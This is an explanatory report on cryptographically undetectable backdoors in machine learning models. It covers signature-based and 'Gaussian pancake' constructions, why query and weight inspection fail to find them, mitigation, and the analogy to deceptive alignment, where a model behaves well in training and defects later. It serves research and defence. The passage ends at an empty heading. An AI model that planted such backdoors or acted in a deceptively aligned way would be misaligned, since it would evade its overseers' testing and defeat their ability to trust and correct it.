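# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning and what they show about checking an AI's motives

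## What is a hidden backdoor, and what would make it undetectable?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change that makes the model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and normally on almost all others. Such a model is a function that takes an input and returns an answer, and a long list of numbers, called weights, determines which answer each input gets. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gets a large number of examples right. No one writes down the resulting rule, and in a large network no one can simply read it off the weights. Whoever trains the model can therefore add a backdoor, leaving the recipient to find out whether it has one.

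Researchers in machine learning and computer security have planted backdoors in networks for years, and others have built detectors that catch some of them. In that work, "undetectable" mostly meant that existing detectors had failed. In 2022, four computer scientists used cryptography to define the term precisely and proved that some backdoors meet the definition. The result interested AI safety researchers, who worry about a similar problem, that a model might behave well whenever its makers check it but differently when they don't.

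### A bank buys a classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and approves or refuses the loan. Before using it, the bank runs it on customer records it withheld from Snoogle and counts the mistakes. This is a sound test of accuracy, because a classifier that gets 90 percent of a few thousand randomly chosen records right will get about 90 percent right on the next few thousand customers of the same sort.

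But the bank has learned almost nothing about rare inputs. Snoogle could have built the classifier so that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, gets it approved. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise turn down.

More testing of the same kind does not help. If a fraction p of all inputs are triggers, then N random tests hit at least one trigger with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most Np. If one input in 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) is a trigger and the bank runs a billion tests, its chance of seeing the hidden behavior even once is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. Running a billion tests every second since the Big Bang would raise that chance to only about one in a trillion.

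If a model passes a billion tests on random inputs, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it misbehaves on fewer than about three inputs in a billion. This makes an accidental failure unlikely, but it doesn't protect against Snoogle's clients, who submit applications designed to trigger the backdoor.

A number as large as 2¹²⁸ is ordinary here. In the simplest construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the hidden mechanism runs n yes-or-no checks on the input against n secret random bits, and an input must pass all of them to trigger the backdoor. If the bank doesn't know the secret, any input it picks passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, however cleverly it chooses. The designer chooses n, and the only real constraint is that an input must be long enough to carry the pattern. A loan amount alone would be too short for 128 checks, but a full customer file would be long enough.

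### Train, Backdoor, Activate

The formal definition has three algorithms in it. Train is the honest procedure: it takes labeled examples and returns a classifier h, which maps every input to 1 or −1 (approve or refuse, in the bank's case). Backdoor is the dishonest procedure. It has access to the same kind of examples and returns a classifier g together with a backdoor key, a secret that Snoogle keeps. Activate is what Snoogle runs for its paying clients. Given an input x and the key, it returns a new input x′ such that

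- x′ lies within a fixed small distance of x, and
- g(x′) = −g(x), so the decision flips.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell classifiers produced by Backdoor from those produced by Train. This means g can't be noticeably less accurate than h, because the bank could then tell them apart with its ordinary test. Triggers can therefore make up only a vanishing share of ordinary inputs.

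The key distinguishes a backdoor from a flaw found in many honestly trained classifiers. Small changes to an image or a record can often flip an ordinary classifier's answer. Researchers call the changed inputs adversarial examples, and anyone can look for them. Snoogle's backdoor is meant for the holder of the key, and it can exist even in a classifier whose training method would otherwise have ruled out adversarial examples.

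The definition doesn't specify how Backdoor works. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), notes from a lecture by one of the four original authors, lists the places where an attacker might interfere: the training data, the random numbers used in training, the training algorithm, or the finished model. Interfering through the data alone is called poisoning, and it gives the attacker much less freedom than writing the weights directly.

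Some backdoors don't need Activate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The vendor might sell tax evaders small changes of wording in the address line, as in the loan scheme. Or it might build in a secret list of people whose filings always pass. The triggers would then be those people's filings, with no perturbation to compute. Both schemes fit the broad definition of a backdoor, in which the model behaves differently on triggers and normally almost everywhere else.

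### Undetectable compared with what?

Training typically starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so a bank that ran Train twice would get two different models. Train therefore determines a distribution of models, some more likely than others, and so does Backdoor. Undetectability is a relation between these two distributions, so the term doesn't apply to a single list of weights.

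Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* uses dice to explain the idea. Rolls of a loaded die are still random, but enough rolls will usually reveal the loading. However, mathematicians can construct pairs of distributions that differ in an important way but are extremely hard to tell apart by looking at samples.

Every claim of undetectability therefore needs a clean reference, and sometimes none is available. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) makes this point about the 2022 proofs for inspectors who can see the weights. In those proofs, the relevant clean weights come from a known random distribution, so a tester has a definite null hypothesis to check a suspect model against. A pretrained model has fixed weights from a distribution that nobody can write down, so the tester does not know what a clean model's weights look like,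 and the theorist cannot prove that a backdoored model's weights resemble them.

Given a reference, the measure of a tester's success is its distinguishing advantage. Let A be any test that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

|Pr[A(g) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|,

the gap between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. A test that flags 90 percent of backdoored models and 10 percent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8. A test that flags everything catches every backdoor in existence and has an advantage of zero. (Catch rates that come without a false-alarm rate are therefore worth very little.) If a coin flip decides which kind of model the tester receives, a test with advantage a can guess right with probability 1/2 + a/2.

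Cryptographers call two distributions computationally indistinguishable when every efficient test has a negligible advantage in telling them apart. Both "efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which works like the length of a key. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. At n = 128, a test that takes n³ steps needs about two million, while one that tries all 2ⁿ secrets needs about 3.4 × 10³⁸. "Negligible" means the advantage eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n, so an efficient tester cannot raise it to a useful level by repeating the test.

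The claim is strong mainly because of the word "every", which includes tests that nobody has invented yet. Pitting attackers against existing detectors could not support such a claim.

The claim that a backdoor is undetectable rests on an unproven assumption. The most basic such assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, since a computer does it instantly and no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Researchers instead show how to turn an efficient backdoor detector into an efficient method for solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, so the backdoor is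 undetectable if the problem really is hard. Some results require only that one-way functions exist, which practically all modern cryptography also depends on. Other results require particular problems to be hard, and a reader who doubts that they are may doubt those results.

In this report, "undetectable" on its own means undetectable in any feasible amount of time. A tester with unlimited time could in principle detect the backdoor by brute force. Under a stronger notion, statistical undetectability, even a test with unlimited time would fail. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims this stronger property for its own construction.

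### What the tester may look at

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs, as many times as an efficient procedure allows. A tester with white-box access has the model's complete description, including every weight and connection. Much of the security literature uses these terms for what the attacker can see, but here they describe what the defender can see. The bank that only measured accuracy used even less information than black-box access provides, because it looked at an average and ignored the individual answers.

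Quanta Magazine illustrates the two kinds of access with two kinds of customer. A company with no expertise in machine learning hands over its data, accepts whatever network comes back and tests it on new cases. A company that knows exactly which network it wants but lacks the computers to train it can specify the training procedure and then examine the network's individual weights.

White-box undetectability is the stronger property, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model. A backdoor can be undetectable by any efficient series of queries and still be visible to anyone who inspects the model's file, as with the 2022 paper's construction from digital signatures.

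### Five things a defender might want

Suppose that the bank has come to distrust Snoogle. There are at least five things it might now try to do.

| Task | What the bank starts with | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Static detection | The model alone | A verdict on whether the model has a backdoor |
| Finding one trigger | The model alone | An input that sets off the hidden behavior |
| Run-time detection | The model and one incoming application | A verdict on that application |
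| Reconstruction | The model, usually with some known triggers and non-triggers | The rule that decides which inputs are triggers |
| Mitigation | The model, sometimes with fresh data | A model, or a single answer, free of the backdoor's influence |

People often call all of these "detecting backdoors", which is misleading because a proof that one is infeasible may not rule out the others.

Static detection is a different task from finding a trigger. If a bank found a trigger and could distinguish it from an ordinary mistake, it would know the model had a backdoor. But the bank might also detect the backdoor from suspicious structure in the weights, without knowing which inputs activate it. Searching for inputs that activate a suspected backdoor is called trigger inversion. When triggers are as rare as one in 2¹²⁸ inputs, a failed search is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

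Knowing one trigger may not help a defender much. If the hidden rule responds to a single odd word, the bank can block that word. But Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a richer rule, such as one that responds to a style of writing, has unlimited triggers, so the attacker can make a new one whenever the defender blocks one. Reconstructing the rule is therefore of interest, because a defender who has it can apply it to every input that arrives to detect triggers at run time.

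Run-time detection is less demanding, because the bank only has to tell that something is wrong with the application in front of it. It doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor or what the rule is. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose to study this task because the 2022 proofs had made static detection look hopeless. Run-time detection also lets the bank act last, since Snoogle has to commit to a model before the bank sees the input meant to exploit it.

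Mitigation sounds the most paradoxical of the five, since it may involve no detection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues borrow a comparison from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, that people wash their hands without first checking them for germs, and washing clean hands does no harm. They distinguish global mitigation, which returns an entire clean model, from local mitigation, which returns a trustworthy answer for one input and can take far fewer resources. Either must take fewer resources than training a new model from scratch, since the bank could do that instead.

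### Deceptive alignment

In all of these cases, somebody planted the behavior. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes how ordinary training might produce something similar without anyone planting it. Suppose a trained model pursues an objective that differs from the one its developers train it on, and can work out that training will change it if it scores poorly. If its objective extends beyond the next update, and it expects the threat of modification to end at some point, then scoring well for now serves that objective. This is called deceptive alignment. The model performs well in training because it reasons about being trained, and it would act differently outside training.

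In the paper's toy example, a robot runs five times in a small grid and is updated only after each of the first two runs. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, an update changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and waits for the updates to stop, it reaches B three times.

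The comparison with backdoors comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and his co-authors did their work. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored model, and a model that would go on behaving well to a clean one. The backdoor's trigger corresponds to the defection trigger, the clue from which the deceptively aligned model concludes that it is no longer in training. A backdoored model and a clean one act alike on nearly every input that a tester would think to try, and so do a deceptively aligned model and one that would go on behaving well. A proof about how hard it is to tell one pair apart might therefore carry over to the other, though in deceptive alignment no attacker chose the trigger and nobody holds a key.

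## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who can only query the model?

A backdoor can be hidden from someone who can only query the model, provided that one-way functions exist. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that Snoogle could add a backdoor to any classifier, and that a bank with only query access would have a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Snoogle doesn't need the training data, because it can add the backdoor to a finished classifier. It places a second, smaller computation beside the classifier to check every input for a digital signature.

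### A backdoor with a password

The crudest backdoor described in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses no signatures. The model checks the least significant bits of the input for a password. If the password is there, the model returns the answer specified by the neighboring bits. Otherwise it behaves normally.

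The warm-up construction of Goldwasser and colleagues replaces the password with a checksum made up of the n secret checks described earlier. Snoogle divides the input's d numbers into n groups, with n much smaller than d, and draws one secret random bit for each group. A group passes if its count of non-negative numbers is odd and its secret bit is 1, or if the count is even and the bit is 0. If all n groups pass, the network returns the sign of one particular input number. Otherwise, it returns the original classifier's answer.

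Flipping the sign of a single number changes its group's count from odd to even or from even to odd. So a client who knows the secret bits can repair each failing group with one flip, and needs at most one more to choose the answer. With 100,000 numbers and 128 groups, this takes at most 129 flips.

This backdoor has two faults. The secret bits are part of the network, so anyone who opens the file can read them. Triggers also reveal the bits. A customer who buys one altered application and knows the grouping can compute the n counts and recover every secret bit, and someone who doesn't know the grouping can still recover them from enough altered applications. Snoogle's first few customers could then alter applications themselves and sell that service to others.

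### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits showing that the holder of a secret key approved a particular message. A phone, for example, stores its manufacturer's public key and rejects any software update whose signature doesn't match. A thief who copies the public key still can't sign a fake update.

A signature scheme has three algorithms:

- Gen produces two keys, a secret signing key and a public verification key.
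- Sign takes the signing key and a message, and returns a signature.
- Verify takes the verification key, a message and a candidate signature, and either accepts or rejects.

The security definition assumes that the forger has the verification key and can request genuine signatures on messages of its choice, up to the number an efficient algorithm can handle. The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient forger still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that it was not given. The 2022 construction uses a strong form of this definition, in which even a new signature on a message that was already signed counts as a forgery.

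Cryptographers had worked out by 1990 how to build such a scheme from any one-way function, so the backdoor needs no further assumption.

### The signature backdoor

Snoogle runs Gen, keeps the signing key as its backdoor key, and builds the verification key into the model. The model then reads every input as three parts (w, y, σ). Most of the application is w, a single bit y stands for the desired decision, and the remaining n bits, σ, are where a signature would go. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored classifier g is

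g(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if Verify accepts σ as a signature on (w, y), and
g(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

An ordinary application also has bits in the σ positions, perhaps the last digits of amounts of money. They don't form a valid signature, so the model returns h's output. For a paying client, Snoogle sets y to the value that means approval, signs w and y together, and writes the signature over σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits and leaves w as it was. Snoogle has to pick positions for σ where nobody will mind odd values.

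The signature covers w, which is what the checksum lacked. A valid signature for one customer's file is worthless on another's.

This works for any h, however it was trained. If h is a neural network, g can be one too, because networks can carry out any computation on bits. Checking a signature normally takes many steps in sequence, and so many layers, but Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by including a transcript of the verification in the signature itself. The network can then check all the steps in parallel and test whether every check passed. This takes a constant number of layers, and four are enough with certain signature schemes based on lattice problems, so a network that already has a hundred layers gets wider but no deeper.

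### Why queries don't find it

The proof shows how to use a successful tester to forge a signature. Suppose an efficient tester A can tell the backdoored classifier g from the clean classifier h by querying. A forger who has only the verification key trains h, runs A, answers all of A's queries with h, and applies Verify to each query as it arrives.

If none of the queries contains a valid signature, A has received exactly the answers that g would have given, and has no basis for telling the two apart. If one of them does, the forger submits it and has broken the signature scheme. Therefore

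|Pr[A(g) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ Pr[some query contains a valid signature],

and the right-hand side is negligible if the scheme is unforgeable.

The argument holds however A chooses its queries, even if A starts from real customer files or adapts each query to the previous answers. The same argument shows that g is as accurate as h, because if ordinary applications contained valid signatures at any noticeable rate, someone could forge signatures just by collecting ordinary applications.

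The assumption that one-way functions exist is hard to dispute, since *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes it as the minimal cryptographic assumption. The definition of undetectability is easier to challenge, because its tester sees the model's answers but not, for example, how long each one took.

The result also affects attempts to certify robustness. If Snoogle adds the signature backdoor to a classifier that has no adversarial examples, the backdoored classifier will pass any efficient query-based test almost exactly as often as the original.

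### Pooling purchased triggers

Each paying client gets a valid signature, and a thousand clients might pool theirs to try to work out how to make more. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if pooling signatures doesn't help the clients make new ones.

The definition of a non-replicable backdoor compares a customer with an outsider. Both have the complete model, but the customer can also ask Snoogle for altered versions of as many applications as it likes, choosing each request based on earlier results. Each must then produce two nearby inputs that get different decisions, and the customer may not use an altered version from Snoogle as its new trigger. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient customer, some efficient outsider succeeds as often, up to a negligible difference. The definition compares the two because h may have ordinary adversarial examples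 that anyone can find.

The signature backdoor meets this definition. A customer who produced a new valid signature would have forged it, which the signature scheme is designed to prevent, so anything new the customer finds must be an ordinary weakness of h. The outsider can find the same weakness without Snoogle. The outsider generates a new pair of keys, replaces the model's verification key with the new one, and runs the customer's procedure, using the new signing key to do what Snoogle would have done.

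Non-replicability is a separate property from undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues compare the 2022 constructions and point out that the one hidden from people who can read the weights is replicable, because a single altered input reveals its key.

### Further training

The bank might train the classifier a little more on its own records, hoping to disrupt any backdoor without finding it. The usual method, gradient descent, computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect the model's error, or loss. The list of these effects is called the gradient. The method then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If a weight's entry in the gradient is zero, the weight does not change.

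The bank's records contain no valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every input during this training. If the verifier's final unit is a switch that stays off under small changes, small changes to the verifier's weights don't affect the error, so gradient descent may adjust the classifier while leaving the verifier intact. Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of their backdoor persist for this reason.

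They also prove, more generally, that for any network N of depth d there is a network N′ that gives the same output on every input and whose gradient is zero for every loss function. N′ has depth d + 1 and a size proportional to N's. To build it, they run three copies of N side by side and add a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight inside a copy can affect only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. Any one weight in the voting unit can also change by almost 1.5 without changing the result. Since each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight alone, every entry is zero.

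This theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, and any network of such units has a zero gradient almost everywhere, which is why practitioners train with smoother units. A bank that tried to train N′ would also find it odd that gradient descent never changed it. A signature backdoor beside an ordinary classifier is less conspicuous, because the classifier can still learn. The theorem also covers only gradient descent, not adding noise to all the weights at once or training a fresh model.

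Whether the backdoors that hide from readers of the weights also persist is a question that Goldwasser and colleagues left open. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built one of them but did not test it under further training. (Planted behaviors in language models have survived safety training, but that is an experimental finding rather than a consequence of this theorem.)

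### What a reader of the weights can do

Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the verifier, and they acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. They also use lattice problems to design verifiers that look more like naturally trained networks, but they can't prove that someone inspecting the network would fail to notice them.

If the bank does recognize the verifier, it knows that the model has a backdoor and can remove the verifier. It can also read the verification key and run Verify on every incoming application, which identifies every trigger without error. Verify and the key together are the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so the bank has done four of the five tasks.

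It still can't do the fifth, which is to find a trigger. The security definition gives the forger the verification key, so the proof doesn't rely on keeping that key secret. Being able to check whether an input is a trigger doesn't help to construct one, just as being able to check a manufacturer's signature doesn't help to sign an update.

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They built cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, aiming to make the hidden behavior impossible to elicit without the secret. An unelicitable backdoor isn't necessarily white-box undetectable, since an inspector might notice the circuit and still be unable to trigger it. Much safety testing consists of searching for prompts that make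 a model misbehave. Against a backdoor of this kind, that search would fail even if the testers used the weights to guide it, and their best hope would be to recognize the circuit itself.

### Tests on image classifiers

The 2022 paper contains no experiments. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature backdoor for image classifiers, using the standard ResNet-18 network and two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They hide a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixels, where people can't see them. A decoder extracts both, and a separate verification program replaces the network's answer if the signature is valid.

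| Images | Accuracy without a valid signature | Accuracy with a valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 1.03% |

Without a valid signature, the accuracies are the same as the clean network's on the same images. This shows that the program works, but the evidence that the backdoor is undetectable still comes from the proof. The matching accuracies are only weak evidence of that, because the classifier itself is unmodified and its answers could hardly have changed.

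A client who timed the model's answers could become suspicious without finding a trigger. With a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, decoding an ImageNet image took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying it. The program has to decode every image to check for a valid signature, so ordinary images should be slow too. The proof doesn't rule out detection by timing because its tester sees only the answers. Ngo and colleagues expect that parallel computing or better ways of hiding the message would reduce the delay. The delay also matters less for larger networks, which take longer to classify an image anyway.

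Signature length was also a constraint. The quantum-resistant signatures are 2,420 bytes long, or about 19,000 bits, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values. The experiments on those images therefore used a scheme with 64-byte signatures.

Ngo and colleagues also put the same mechanism to legitimate use as a watermark, which lets a model's owner prove that a competitor is running a stolen copy. Given valid signatures, the watermarked model returned the owner's chosen labels for all 100 deliberately mislabeled test images. Without valid signatures, it did so for 14 percent of the images in the CIFAR-10 version and none in the ImageNet version. Retraining the classifier doesn't remove the watermark, because the verifier is separate. But a thief who has the files could delete the verifier, and the scheme also fails if the thief trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers.

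The 2022 paper proposes putting the verifier inside the network, which creates a problem that a separate program avoids. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) note that cryptographic algorithms are designed for digital computers, which work on bits, but neural networks work on real numbers. An attacker can feed such a network values other than 0 and 1. *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a conference talk, reports that the natural way of turning block ciphers (a common type of encryption) into networks can be broken in linear time.

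That result concerns ciphers, which contain a secret key, whereas a signature verifier has no secret to extract. But a carelessly built verifier might accept an input with values between those that represent bits, even though it corresponds to no signature. Anyone who found such an input would have a trigger without forging a signature. The 2022 proof avoids this problem by assuming that inputs are strings of bits, or that the network first converts each number to a bit by taking its sign. An implementation with smoother units would have to enforce that conversion exactly to keep the guarantee.

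## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who reads every weight?

In one simple kind of network, a backdoor can be hidden even from someone who reads every weight, if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Such a reader can spot the signature backdoor because its verifier is an extra component beside the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor that adds no components. Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers the training algorithm uses, so the bank receives a network of exactly the shape it ordered, trained by the algorithm it specified on the data it supplied. No efficient test can tell this network from a clean one.

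### Random Fourier features

The simplest classifiers are linear. They multiply each number in the input by a weight, add up the results and approve the application if the total is high enough. A linear classifier can't learn to approve medium-sized loans while refusing very small and very large ones, because its total only moves in one direction as the loan grows. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed a way around this that takes little computation, called random Fourier features. Their method passes the input through a layer of random waves and trains a linear classifier on the heights of the waves.

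For each feature i, the algorithm draws a list of numbers gᵢ, as long as the input x, from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). It also draws a phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. The feature's value is cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)), where the inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With m features, the classifier is

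h(x) = sgn( w₁ cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(⟨gₘ, x⟩ + bₘ)) ),

where sgn returns 1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The gᵢ and bᵢ stay as the algorithm drew them.

The sum ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ can be read as a number of turns around a circle. The cosine depends only on the final position, so 0.3 turns and 7.3 turns give the same value.

### Half a turn

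Snoogle's backdoor key is a list of numbers s, which Activate adds to the application to get x′ = x + s. This rotates feature i by a further ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ turns. If Snoogle drew the gᵢ honestly at random, these extra rotations would end at points all over the circle. Instead, it draws them so that every ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. The whole turns make no difference, and the half turn leads to the opposite point of the circle, where the cosine has the opposite sign. Every feature changes sign, so the total does too, and the decision flips.

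Suppose that the key is (1, 2), the application is (0.2, 0.1), and the network has three features.

| gᵢ | bᵢ | wᵢ | Turns | Cosine | Turns added by the key | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.0) | 0.90 | −0.6 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 2.5 | −0.81 |
| (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.31 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| (1.1, −0.8) | 0.31 | −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.95 | −0.5 | 0.95 |

The weighted total is −0.45 before the change, so the bank refuses the loan. Afterwards it is 0.45, and the bank approves. (An application that the bank would have approved gets refused, so Snoogle should check its own copy of the model before adding the key.)

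This argument doesn't depend on the output weights, so Snoogle can train them honestly by any method the bank prefers, including methods designed to produce linear classifiers with certified robustness.

The inner products only need to be near half-integers. If each one is within τ of a half-integer and the output weights are scaled to length 1, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the error in the total by roughly √m × τ. They assume the classifier's totals are never too close to zero, so a small enough τ guarantees the flip. An application that lies on the boundary might not flip, but ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples would easily push it across.

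### Why the altered numbers look random

If we plot the gᵢ as points in space, honest draws form a round cloud. Snoogle's draws form a cloud with the same overall shape, but the points lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the key. One layer holds the points with ⟨g, s⟩ near 2.5, the next holds those near 3.5, and so on. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

Anyone who viewed the cloud from the right direction would see the layers. But the gap between layers is 1 divided by the key's length, which is 2√d for a key with d entries. For d = 100, the gap is a twentieth of the cloud's standard deviation. The layers blur together when viewed from three degrees off the right direction, and in 100 dimensions only about one direction in 10¹²⁸ is that close. The spectral methods used by some existing backdoor detectors look for directions in which the data are unusually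 spread out, so they don't help with a cloud that is spread almost equally in every direction.

The reason to doubt that a tester could find a faster method than searching one direction at a time comes from a problem called Learning With Errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. There is a secret list s of whole numbers, and the tester receives many pairs (a, ⟨a, s⟩ + e), where a is a random list, e is a small random error, and the arithmetic wraps around at some number q, as hours wrap around at 12. The tester could recover s with school algebra if there were no errors, but with them nobody knows an efficient way even to tell the pairs from random ones.

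Regev connected this problem to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A standard lattice problem is to find a short step from one grid point to another, given only long steps to combine. He proved that an efficient solution to Learning With Errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for such problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on no such algorithm existing.

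The pancakes come from a version with real numbers, Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang published in 2021. Each sample is a pair (y, z), where y is a list of d standard Gaussian numbers. The tester must decide between two cases:

- z = ⟨y, s⟩ + e, keeping only the part after the decimal point, where s is a secret list of length at least 2√d
- z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y.

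Bruna and colleagues used a quantum reduction to prove that this is also as hard as the lattice problems. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* describes later work that gave a simpler reduction, directly from Learning With Errors, that doesn't need quantum computing.

The step from CLWE to the backdoor is to discard every sample whose z isn't close to ½. If z was unrelated to y, the remaining y's are still ordinary Gaussian draws. If z came from the secret s, the remaining y's all have ⟨y, s⟩ near a half-integer, so they are pancakes. A test that could distinguish pancakes from ordinary draws would therefore solve CLWE.

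The last step goes from the draws to the network. Suppose someone has an efficient test for backdoored networks. Given a set of draws of unknown origin, we can use them as the gᵢ, train the output weights honestly, and run the test on the resulting network. This gives us an efficient test for the draws. The argument holds even if the test uses the training data as well as the weights, because we have the data too. Timing the network's answers might expose a signature verifier, but it doesn't help here because the network runs the same computation as a clean one.

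The key described so far changes every number in the application. To change fewer, Snoogle picks d of the D input positions at random, hides the pancakes there, and uses ordinary Gaussian draws everywhere else. With D = 10,000 and d = 100, the key changes 1 percent of the numbers. The proof's protection depends on d rather than D, because a tester facing the d-dimensional problem could add the ordinary draws itself. A key that changes fewer numbers therefore relies on a smaller lattice problem, which is easier to solve.

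### Building it in Python

A team from Old Dominion University and the Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research built the backdoor with numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries, and described it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, published in September 2026. Their main test used 64 input numbers, 1,200 features and a key that changes 10 of the inputs. The backdoored network was 68.8 percent accurate, compared with 68.4 percent for a clean one.

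At first, the key flipped only 86.9 percent of decisions. The team traced this to the tolerance τ, which their program had set to 0.1. This made √m × τ about 3.5, far too large for the proof's guarantee to hold. When they reduced τ to 0.001, the key flipped at least 99.8 percent of decisions. A random fake key flipped about half at both settings.

Tightening the tolerance made the gᵢ harder to produce. The obvious method is to make ordinary draws and keep those that land near a half-integer. This kept about a fifth of the draws at the loose tolerance, but with larger keys and a tight tolerance, it would have needed tens of millions of draws or more to produce 1,200 features. The team derived a formula for drawing from the pancakes directly, so no draws are discarded.

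They then ran six statistical checks for the backdoor. Three examined the weights, for example by comparing them with a bell curve, and three compared the outputs of the backdoored and clean networks. None found a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Checks of the weights and outputs across ten combinations of input size, key size and number of features also found nothing.

This is weak evidence of undetectability, because the checks were general-purpose and none searched for the hidden direction. To rule out that the output checks were too insensitive, the team also ran them on pairs of clean networks and again found no difference. That result shows only that the checks rarely raise false alarms. To measure their sensitivity, the team would have needed to test a network with a flaw that the checks ought to catch.

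The team acknowledges that it did not implement the reduction from lattice problems, and warns that the sizes it used, at most 128 inputs and 40 changed numbers, may be too small for CLWE to be hard. It also did not try a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers, or the defense of smoothing inputs with random noise. The team did show that planting the backdoor takes ordinary programming skill and no cryptographic software.

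### Certifying the random numbers

The bank might demand proof that Snoogle trained the model honestly. Cryptographers have designed protocols for verifiable delegation, in which whoever runs a long computation also produces a proof that the client can check much faster than it could repeat the work. But Snoogle could give a valid proof that it ran the right algorithm on the right data and still deliver a backdoored model. The algorithm needs random numbers, and if Snoogle chooses them, it can plant the backdoor by drawing them from the pancake-shaped distribution instead of the one the algorithm specifies.

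(Cryptographers had worried about tampered randomness before. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that a random number generator in a US government standard might contain a back door.)

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close this gap. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, as part of the input. Snoogle could somehow prove that it sampled them correctly. Or a group of servers could generate them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple version, each server commits to a random string before seeing anyone else's, and then they all reveal their strings and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one server is honest.

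If the bank supplies the random numbers, it can easily check part of a model that uses random Fourier features. Training doesn't change the first layer, so the bank can compare the gᵢ in the finished model with the ones it sent. It still needs a proof for the output weights, or has to train them itself. In a network where training changes every layer, the bank can't make this comparison and needs a proof covering all of training.

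Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, though they hope the technology will improve. They consider it a more serious limitation that the bank has to specify the training algorithm in advance. The bank can do this if it is only renting computers. But if it hires Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle chooses the algorithm, and a proof that Snoogle followed its own algorithm gives the bank much less assurance.

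### A version for ReLU networks

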